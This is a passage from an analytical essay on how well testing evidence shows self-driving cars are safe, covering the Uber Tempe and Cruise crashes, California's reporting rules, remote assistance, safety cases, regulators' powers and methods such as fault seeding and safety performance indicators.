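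The one-second delay probably made less difference than it seems to, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately under that limit would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

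The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

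About 19 minutes earlier on the same trip, the software had alerted the safety driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A test of how quickly operators respond to alerts would have given a reassuring result, but it would not have shown whether she would notice a failure that came without an alert.

The operator deliberately broke the rules by watching television on her phone, so her case isn't the clearest example of attention that drifts by itself. The NTSB still calls her long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. Uber checked its in-car video only occasionally, yet it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in 11 months. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's safety management as a contributor.

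Before the crash, operators hid the software's inability to anticipate jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course, but had not designed the software to expect it. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car never hit a pedestrian. Anyone relying on this record could have thought that the software handled pedestrians well.

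Uber had also switched off a backup that didn't depend on anyone's attention: Volvo's emergency braking. It was inactive while Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British car-testing centre, got broadly similar results on a track with a real car and a dummy.

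### What California's takeover counts could not show

Until California changed its rules in 2026, companies testing there had to report how often their cars left self-driving mode. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a switch out of that mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take immediate control. Ranking companies by test miles per disengagement was the obvious way to use the reports.

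This definition left companies to judge whether safety had required a takeover. Suppose two companies have equally good cars, and each drives 100,000 miles with 100 takeovers. One reports every takeover, which gives 1,000 miles per disengagement. The other simulates what would have happened without each takeover, decides that only ten were necessary, and reports 10,000. A company could also improve its figure by testing on easy roads, or by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous. Even honest figures are not comparable if one company tests in a crowded city centre and another on quiet suburban streets.

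The count also weighted every takeover equally. Under California's definition, the Tempe crash would probably have counted as one disengagement, because the operator took the wheel just before the impact. It might not have been counted at all if she had never looked up.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the state dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It says the reports covered any switch out of self-driving mode, including routine and precautionary ones, but the old rule defined disengagements more narrowly. If the regulator and the companies disagreed about what to count, that alone would have made the figures hard to interpret.

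The replacement rules took effect in stages after their approval on 28 April 2026. A company now has to report a safety driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the software from driving reliably. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists other new data companies must supply, including hard braking, miles travelled and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car gets stuck. The exact duties depend on the permit type and whether the car needs a driver, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

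This is an improvement, because instruments can measure hard braking without anyone judging whether it was necessary. But "system failure" is still open to interpretation. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures on its fatal trip, because it was working as designed, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for jaywalkers. A company could argue that such a gap is a limitation rather than a malfunction, although the broader term "degradation" might cover it.

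The new rules also require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company can test an ordinary-sized car without one. By the zero-failure rule, driving that distance without an injury crash is consistent with a rate as high as one every 17,000 miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's cities. That limit would apply only to the car and the safety driver together. The state also asks for a safety case, which has to provide most of the evidence that the car can drive alone.

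### Four conditions for remote assistance

Unlike a safety driver, a remote assistant usually learns of a problem only when the car sends a request for help. Koopman lists four conditions that remote assistance must meet.

The car has to detect when it needs a remote assistant's help. Machine-learned software tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and a car that misreads a scene with high confidence will carry on without contacting anyone, so its mistake won't appear in the log of requests.

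To understand the scene, a remote assistant may need to see what happened before the car requested help. Live video of a person lying on the ground doesn't show whether the car hit them or they tripped. The assistant might also need to know that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or that something is under its tyres.

Remote assistance can prevent a crash only if the assistant has enough time and the authority to act. Koopman thinks an assistant could need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene. In ten seconds, a car at 30 mph travels 440 feet, so remote assistance is mainly useful once the car has slowed or stopped somewhere safe. It could not have helped in Tempe, where the car hit the woman less than six seconds after first detecting her. Even when there is time, a company's rules may forbid the assistant to move the car.

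The operator also has to guard against the assistant's mistakes. If the car requests help because it can't identify the colour of a traffic light, it can't detect a wrong answer. Koopman wants companies to train, qualify and monitor their assistants. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, would allow assistants to answer only the types of request for which they have trained and passed an assessment.

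A weakness in any of these steps limits the whole system. Suppose a car asks for help in 90% of the situations it can't handle. The assistant understands the scene in 95% of those cases, has enough time and authority in 95% of the rest, and then gives the right answer 98% of the time. The car and the assistant together resolve only about 80% of the situations the car can't handle alone. An audit of the request log would show a success rate of 88%, because the log leaves out the situations where the car should have asked for help but didn't.

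Koopman writes that every self-driving car incident in the news is a failure to meet one of these four conditions. This is nearly true by definition, since any mistake a car makes without asking for help counts as a failure to ask. The list is more useful for deciding what to measure.

### The San Francisco power cut

Remote assistance can work well for one car and still fail when hundreds of cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights on major roads. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but there were so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused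 its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could often get through a dark junction. They show much less about the remote assistance, because Waymo's account omits the number of requests, the length of the delays and the number of staff.

An invented example shows how such a backlog can form. A city has 300 robotaxis and ten assistants, who each take one minute to answer a request. Normally a car drives for an hour between requests, so about five assistants are busy at any time and cars rarely wait. During a power cut, each car needs help after every six minutes of driving. The assistants can still answer only ten requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 30 minutes. In that time it drives for six minutes, spends one with an assistant and waits for 23, possibly in the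 middle of a junction.

In a test with ten cars and the same ten assistants, no car would have to wait, even in the same power cut. Waymo reports that its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, which may have given it similar false confidence. Normal growth can make the problem worse. In everyday traffic, requests from a large fleet average out, so a company can manage with fewer assistants per car. It then has less spare capacity when one event makes every car request help at once.

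Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He seems right about the backlog, but the software also contributed to it by sending so many requests about junctions it could probably have handled alone.

More remote assistants would not have solved every problem. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to move particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also affected mobile networks. Assistants cannot help a car that has lost its connection.

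In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the outage shows a need to regulate remote assistance. California has since moved towards this. The California DMV's rules for commercial fleets require companies to have a backup communications network and to describe what the car can do if the link fails. The January draft of the testing rules also calls for a description of how companies decide how many assistants to have available. A regulator could use that description to ask whether the plan allows for a power cut, but it doesn't guarantee enough staff.

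Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars more information about outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue but also removes some human checks. Waymo could use its logs to find out how much protection those checks gave. If assistants almost always agreed with what the car planned to do, the checks mostly added delay. If they corrected one plan in 100, removing 1,000 checks would let through about ten wrong decisions, unless the new information also improves the car's judgement.

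### When a backup is real protection

A backup that catches mistakes reduces risk, so it isn't safety theatre. A safety driver who corrects 99% of dangerous mistakes makes a road test 100 times safer than with the same software alone. Despite his criticism, Koopman sees nothing wrong with remote assistants if companies use them safely, and he thinks robotaxis are not yet viable for general use without them.

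Waymo's low rate of injury crashes also reflects the effects of its remote assistants, both good and bad. The rate is therefore a fair measure of the service passengers use, as long as the level of assistance stays the same. It is weaker evidence of how safe a future fleet with half as many assistants per car would be.

A developer can't show how much protection a backup gives without measuring how often the software needs help and how often the help works. Engineers could test safety drivers by staging failures on a closed track, without warning, after long uneventful periods. Under the zero-failure rule, drivers would have to catch about 300 staged failures without a miss to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%. At one failure every two hours, that would take about 600 hours of driving. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe, so each would have had to drive for less than three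 hours. People may be more alert on a test track than on an ordinary night shift, so the test would probably underestimate how often they miss failures on the road.

Reviewers would have to check a random sample of drives in which the car did not ask a remote assistant for help, and look for moments when it should have. Managers could also mix recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' normal work to find out how often the assistants are wrong.

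To judge that error rate, the developer has to compare it with what the car would have done without an answer. Suppose that, in 10,000 questions about school buses, the car's own best guess is wrong 300 times and the assistants are wrong 50 times. The assistants prevent 250 errors only if the car would have acted on its guesses. If an unsure car would have waited for the bus to leave, its wrong guesses would have hurt nobody, while some of the assistants' 50 wrong answers could send a car past children.

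Companies also need to test whether their remote assistants can handle requests from a whole fleet at once. Koopman wants companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one. In a drill, a company could send simulated requests from every car in a city to the assistants on shift, cut the connection to some of the cars, and measure how long the most delayed cars would block the road.

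## Why organisations accept weak evidence

Staged failures and fleet-wide drills cost money, and they are most useful when they reveal problems. A company with a launch date has reasons to prefer tests that its cars will pass, even if nobody there wants an unsafe car.

### How a launch date changes the purpose of a test

During early development, a failed test helps engineers because it shows them what to fix. Once managers have promised a launch date, the same failure also causes a delay. The delay is certain and somebody has to explain it, whereas the crash it might prevent is unlikely and could be years away. If an unrepaired fault has a 2% chance of causing a serious crash within a year, about 49 out of 50 managers who ignore it will see no serious crash that year. They may conclude that the warning was exaggerated and take the next one less seriously. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called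 this "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Shuttle managers had got used to damaged seals because earlier flights had come back safely.

Uber's self-driving division seems to have drifted this way before the Tempe crash, although some of the evidence comes from anonymous employees. Uber was losing money and hoped driverless cars would save it the cost of paying drivers. Fortune (2018) reported that the company had planned to launch a service in Arizona by December 2018, and that its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to visit Phoenix in April. Khosrowshahi had reportedly considered closing the division, so employees wanted to show him their progress on a test ride, according to Business Insider.

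The division also increased its total test mileage from one million miles in September 2017 to over three million by the crash in March 2018. Half a dozen employees told Business Insider that Eric Meyhofer, who ran the division, wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive figures such as miles driven. But three million miles is far too few to show how often the cars would kill someone. Even with no safety driver, a car with ten times the human death rate would have a 72% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

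Employees also told Business Insider that managers pressed engineers to make the car ride more smoothly before a demonstration, which meant it would no longer respond to everything it detected, real or not. This fits the NTSB's finding that the car had a one-second braking delay, which Uber said it had added because of false alarms. The NTSB did not link the delay to a demonstration, so the employees' explanation remains an allegation.

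A few days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who managed Uber's self-driving truck operations, emailed senior managers that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". Fortune (2018) reports that Miller counted damage to a car nearly every other day in February and complained that they shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". At that rate, the cars would hit something about 200 times in three million miles. The NTSB lists only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in most of them someone else hit the Uber car. Miller may also have counted minor scrapes and collisions under manual control. A manager who saw only the 37 cases could have thought that other drivers were the main problem, while Miller mostly blamed Uber's operators and technology.

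### Uber's safety management in 2018

The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also had the safety manager's duties, despite having no experience in safety management. The same person therefore had to keep the cars on the road and decide when that was too dangerous. When Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one, nobody independent of operations was responsible for objecting.

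Uber had safety rules, but it often didn't check whether anyone followed them. Its policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash. The operator in Tempe never had one, even after the crash, when her supervisor came to the scene. (The NTSB did not think impairment played a part.) She had also received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but the criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so it could not show whether she watched the road. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of her at work before the crash.

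Uber restarted testing nine months after the crash with an independent safety department, two people in each car, and cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also changed the frequency of its own radar so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Engineers solved that problem within months, so the obstacle before the crash was probably Uber's priorities more than the technology.

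The NTSB traced Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency to an "inadequate safety culture". That phrase can explain almost any accident in hindsight. The lack of a safety manager and the unwatched videos of operators are better evidence of the problem, because an outsider could have found both before the fatal crash.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

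Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was also under pressure to grow. GM told investors in its 2022 annual report that Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible", with safety as the "gating metric". On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission found that Cruise had met the commission's requirements and allowed it to expand its driverless passenger service (*Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service*, 2023).

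Fifty-three days later, a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. Both reports are in a filing by Cruise (2024). Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data:

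| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph. The Cruise car, in the next lane, was doing 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, began to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph and registered a side collision |
| 1.78 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | It moved off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
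| 5.8 | It registered a fault because one wheel was turning differently from the others |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good |

Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Such a driver needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and over a second more to stop, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the car could have hit her more gently. The car's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the effects of one. The car sped up slightly after the Nissan hit her. Exponent did not calculate how much difference earlier braking would have made.

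The dragging is harder to excuse. After an impact, the software used the objects it had just been tracking to determine which part of the car had been hit. Only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, was in view of the lidar sensors, so the software calculated that she was beside the car. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after this type of side collision. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on.

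Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them, and the car finally stopped because of the apparent wheel fault. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have continued without investigating.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so the danger was of the kind that ISO 21448 covers. Cruise's road record was almost no evidence that its cars were free of this danger. In more than five million miles, no Cruise car had injured a pedestrian, so none of those miles could show what the car would do with an injured person under it. A track test with a dummy low on the ground could have shown this, although that test is much easier to think of in hindsight.

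Outsiders still don't know whether Cruise's engineers had considered the danger, because neither investigation covered the company's safety process. Quinn Emanuel left that process to people with engineering expertise, and Exponent said a review of Cruise's overall safety systems and culture was out of scope. Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's.

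### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on the morning of 3 October. The dragging was described as "the biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting. The staff giving the briefings still planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

| Audience | Briefing on 3 October | What it learned about the dragging |
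|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video call, 10:30 a.m. | Cruise paused the video at the impact and never resumed it, but sent a full copy that afternoon |
| California DMV | Meeting, 11:30 a.m. | The video probably froze or went blank, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise uploaded the full video ten days later |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Phone call, about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing. On 19 October Cruise sent the video with a written account that mentioned the pull-over but not the dragging |
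| San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies | Video call, 3:30 p.m. | The video played properly, and officials asked about the movement straight away |
| Journalists | Video shown individually | Nothing. The clip ended before the Cruise car hit her |

On the afternoon call, the video worked and showed the dragging. But Cruise didn't go back to the agencies that had missed it, even after engineers had presented a detailed analysis to senior managers around midday. Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership and a fixation on correcting early news reports, which had left out the Nissan and made the Cruise car seem solely responsible. Correcting those reports was fair, but Cruise kept giving reporters the incomplete story after it had the full video.

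Some staff also had a conflict of interest. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices that day to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco, so the government affairs team had to explain the worst crash in the company's history to the agency whose permission Cruise needed to expand.

The first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging for more mundane reasons. Federal rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the reports mainly to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging when he filed the first one. An update was due a week later. He needed approval to add anything new, but could report no change without review. He asked colleagues whether there was any update, particularly on the woman's condition. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning only her condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA there were no updates. The dragging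 first appeared in the third report, on 3 November, after GM had pressed for it.

This procedure made it easier to file a false report than a true one. It is a small example of probative blindness, because the form would have looked the same whatever had happened to the woman.

Quinn Emanuel found mistakes of judgement behind the omission but did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators. It argued that Cruise would probably not have sent NHTSA the full video on the same day if it had wanted to hide the dragging. However, there was some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV didn't notice the dragging. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report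 To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, and this one concerned the written report, not the failed video calls. Even so, a bad internet connection can no longer explain the whole episode.

The Cruise case combined two problems that need different remedies. The misread impact, the map error and the failure to recognise a person under the car made up a failure mode that Cruise apparently hadn't foreseen, but that better hazard analysis or testing might have found. The silence in the meetings, the incomplete reports and the partial account given to journalists were failures of candour, which no driving test would have prevented. They also prolonged the physical risk, since Cruise's driverless cars stayed on San Francisco's streets for another three weeks before the DMV acted.

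On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the car's behaviour and the failure to disclose it. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles, with a software update that would have kept the car still. The penalties came later:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information
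- $1.5 million to NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully, as Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, reports
- a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement

The fines totalled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company owned by GM. A company weighing only the fines might have thought silence was worth the risk. Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. It cut its workforce by 24% that December, and a year later GM stopped funding its robotaxi business.

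### Do safety cases invite one-sided evidence?

A safety case is supposed to expose weak evidence by connecting each test result to the claim it supports, but its critics think it can hide weak evidence instead. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan, found that the people who prepared the safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because Nimrods had flown for some 30 years. The RAF was already using the aircraft, so the safety case could hardly influence whether to put it into service. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, handed over the safety case with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the job was finished.

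Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret doubtful results in its favour. She recommends that engineers instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

Leaving out failed tests can make a safety case very weak evidence, even when every statement in it is true. Suppose an unsafe car passes any given test half the time, and its safety case contains five passes. If the team ran only five tests, the car had a 3% chance of producing that record, so the passes are good evidence against its being so unsafe. If the team ran 20 tests and included only the five best results, the same car had a 99% chance of producing that record, so the passes are almost no evidence of safety, although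 the two safety cases could be identical.

There is little direct evidence about how well safety cases work. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York and his colleagues, who research and teach safety cases, acknowledge this, and Rae and his colleagues found much the same. Better evidence would be hard to get, because companies that write good safety cases probably do other things well too, and serious accidents are rare. But the same uncertainty applies to Leveson's alternative. An engineer whose employer wants to launch can search half-heartedly for hazards as easily as they can look for evidence that the car is safe.

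Defenders of safety cases reply that critics can at least challenge a written argument. If a developer submits 10,000 test results and a signature, critics have to guess why the developer thinks the results are enough. They can question a stated reason, such as "the car is safe after a collision because it pulls out of traffic", by asking what happens when a person is under the car.

Several proposals would require authors to look for such objections themselves. John Goodenough and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University would measure confidence by how many specific reasons for doubt the authors have identified and eliminated. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want a safety case to record "defeaters", which are reasons a claim or its evidence might be wrong, along with the answer to each. For Cruise, one defeater would have been that the car might misjudge where it had been hit. Engineers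 could then have staged impacts at different points and counted the misjudgements. A team can still miss doubts that don't occur to it or fill the list with easy ones. Listing every relevant test, including the failures, would also help because it prevents the selection in the calculation above.

Independent assessors can raise doubts that the authors missed. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment but allows the assessor to work for the developer. An in-house assessor may understand the system better than an outsider, but may also hope for promotion from the managers who want to launch. Outside firms also have clients to please. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod project, and Haddon-Cave found that it should not have endorsed the work. An assessor's independence depends on who pays, who can end the contract, and whether the assessor can publish an objection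 or take it to a regulator.

The critics seem right about what happens when a company writes a safety case mainly to get approval. That is a reason to change who reviews safety cases and what they must contain, but a weak reason to abolish them. Cruise's or Uber's managers would have had the same incentives without a written argument, and outsiders would have had less to criticise.

### Who can refuse a driverless car?

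A regulator can make up for weak internal review only if it sees the evidence and has the power to reject it. The main approaches, as of late 2026, differ on both points:

| Rules | Who checks the evidence before launch | Could the check return a "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | The manufacturer | No, but NHTSA can investigate and order a recall afterwards |
| California | The DMV, and the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services | Yes, and both can suspend permission later |
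| UN regulation | A national approval authority, usually with a technical testing body | Yes |
| Britain | The Secretary of State for Transport | Yes, once the full scheme is in force |

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards. Those standards barely cover how well software drives. The NTSB notes that Uber broke none of them when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking, because they did not require such a system. NHTSA also invites developers to publish a safety self-assessment covering 12 areas. By the NTSB's 2019 report, only 16 had done so, although 62 held permits to test in California. The assessments varied widely in detail, and NHTSA published no evaluation of them. The NTSB recommended making them compulsory and having NHTSA assess them, but they are still voluntary. An assessment can usefully describe what a company does, but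 citing it as proof of safety is close to pure theatre, because nobody has to submit one and nobody can reject it.

Federal regulators have more power after something goes wrong. Crash reports are compulsory, which is why Cruise's omission could become a crime. Under this approach, the public has to be exposed to a danger before anyone outside the company can act on it. But officials may not know enough to judge a new technology in advance, and could keep safer cars off the road by demanding the wrong tests.

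In California, a developer needs separate DMV permits before it can test with a safety driver, test without one, or deploy its cars to the public. Since April 2026 the rules have also called for a safety case. The DMV took action against Cruise in 2023 and issued its freeway order against Waymo in November 2026, but both actions followed incidents on public roads. The earlier approvals show how much the regulators' checks can miss. In 2023 the DMV also depended on another agency to tell it that the Cruise car had moved again after stopping.

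A state's refusal also applies only within its own borders. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company would not apply for a testing permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, which imposed few restrictions. The NTSB later listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors in the Tempe crash.

In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving systems. It follows the approval system that Europe and Japan use for ordinary cars. A national authority examines the maker's safety management and safety case, checks the claims with tests, and can refuse approval before launch. The maker then has to monitor its cars in use and report on them. But makers can usually choose which country's authority to approach, and other countries that apply the regulation generally have to accept the approval. Makers also pay the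 testing bodies for their work. Both arrangements could favour lenient examiners, and one weak authority could affect safety in every country that accepts its approvals.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than average human driving. The government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Safety is judged under principles that aim for at least the level of a "careful and competent" human driver, which excludes drunk and distracted drivers. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and inspectors can investigate incidents without having to assign blame.

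The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold information it must provide. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result, and senior managers can be personally liable. An executive in Cruise's position would have had a strong reason to read the report before the paralegal sent it. But the government did not plan to have the full scheme running until the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how often officials will refuse a car, or how well they will recognise a safety case that leaves out failures.

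## How to measure what testing has missed and limit the harm

Officials who can refuse to approve a driverless car still need some idea of what its tests have missed. A developer can't list failures no one has seen, but it can estimate how many remain and plan its launch so that an unforeseen failure hurts fewer people.

### Planting faults and comparing teams

Planted faults show how good a test suite is and can help estimate how many real faults remain. Someone outside the test team puts 20 dangerous faults into a copy of the driving software, such as one that makes it ignore trailers. The testers, who don't know what the faults are, run their usual tests and report everything they find. Suppose they find 15 of the planted faults and 30 real ones. They caught 75% of the planted faults, so if real faults are equally easy to find, the 30 are 75% of a total of 40, and 10 would still be hidden.

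The estimate is too low if planted faults are easier to find than real ones, which they often are, because an engineer had to think of them. If the tests catch only half of the real faults, the 30 they found leave another 30 hidden. The sample is also small. Catching 15 of 20 planted faults is consistent with a true detection rate of 51% to 91%, so even if planted and real faults are equally easy to find, between about three and 29 real faults remain hidden.

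Developers could make planted faults more realistic by basing them on faults that earlier tests missed. A variant is more informative than an exact copy, because engineers usually add a new test after each such failure, so the suite would easily catch the copy. For example, if the original fault made the car set off too early after stopping for a school bus, the variant could make it set off too early after stopping for a crossing guard.

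Another method, which needs no planted faults, is to have two teams test the same version of the software independently and then compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 30 faults, the other finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it is equally good at finding all the other faults, its 24 are 40% of the total, so the total is 60. The teams have found 42 different faults, which leaves 18 unfound. Even if that assumption holds, chance could put the total anywhere from the 42 already found to about 75.

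This estimate is also usually too low, because both teams find the easy faults. Suppose a car has 30 easy faults and 70 hard ones, and each team finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team would find about 25 faults, with 11 or 12 in common. The estimate would be about 16 unseen faults, when there are more than 60. Sharing a simulator makes the underestimate worse, since neither team can find a fault that the simulator can't reproduce. If the teams divide the work, with one testing freeways and the other city streets, they will have few faults in common and the estimate will be too high.

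Both methods count faults, whereas the Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. A release board needs both the count and that probability, because 18 unseen faults could all be trivial or could include one that kills people every month.

### Thresholds that reopen a safety claim

Once its cars are on the road, a developer can check its safety case against how they behave. For this, UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators (SPIs), which attach a threshold to a claim in the safety case. Koopman and Kane (2021) explain in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* that the threshold has to come from the safety argument. For example, whether it is acceptable for a camera to miss 1% of pedestrians depends on what the other sensors catch.

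A single rare event isn't enough to tell whether the rate claimed in the safety case is too low. Suppose the safety case allows one event of a certain kind per 100 million miles, and the fleet has three in its first 50 million. At the claimed rate, the fleet would average 0.5 events over that distance, and the chance of three or more would be about 1.4%, so the developer should re-examine the claim.

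| Events in 50 million miles | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the real rate is 3 times the limit | Chance if it is 10 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 2 or more | 9% | 44% | 96% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 19% | 88% |

If the company waits for three events before acting, it will probably miss an event rate that is three times too high, but if it acts on one, it will often investigate a claim that is true. A company with 200 such indicators, each with a 1.4% chance of a false alarm, should expect about three false alarms each period.

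Frequent events give a faster warning than rare ones. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 requires developers to use "leading" indicators, which can change before anyone gets hurt, as well as "lagging" ones, which count harm that has already happened. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, gives hard braking as an example of a leading indicator in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). Braking hard once may prevent a crash, but a rise in the rate of hard braking suggests that something has changed.

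For school buses, a developer could measure how often a car moves off while the bus's lights are still flashing. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 encounters, the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a day, and a new release moves off too early in one encounter in 500. The fleet would commit about four violations on the first day, compared with the 0.2 a day expected at the limit. The company could act that evening, without waiting for a citation.

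Ratiu and colleagues point out that an SPI can also stay below its threshold while the claim is false. If the car's software doesn't recognise a school bus, it won't log the encounter, and the figures will look perfect. Austin's school district could see what Waymo's cars did because it had its own cameras. Ratiu and colleagues suggest a second layer of monitoring, which raises an alarm when a crash or other loss happens without a warning from any lower-level indicator. The alarm shows that the indicators were inadequate, but only after the loss.

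### Hazard analysis that starts from control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Waymo uses to find unsafe interactions between working parts, looks for dangers before there is anything to measure. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out four steps. Engineers decide which losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause each of them. An action can be unsafe in four ways. Take the command to pull over after a collision, which made the Cruise car drag a woman along the street in 2023:

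- The car doesn't pull over, and stays in fast traffic.
- It pulls over when it shouldn't, because someone is underneath.
- It pulls over too early or too late, for instance before a passing cyclist has cleared its path.
- It stops pulling over too soon and blocks a lane, or continues for too long.

Engineers would then ask why the software might pull over with someone underneath the car. It might have misidentified where the impact was, or its sensors might be unable to detect a person there. The engineers could require the car to stay still until it has ruled out both. They can think of this failure without having seen it before, although doing so is much easier after the crash.

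STPA doesn't have to take much staff time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Fixing these defects in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made that judgement in hindsight, though, and computer services are easier to diagram than traffic.

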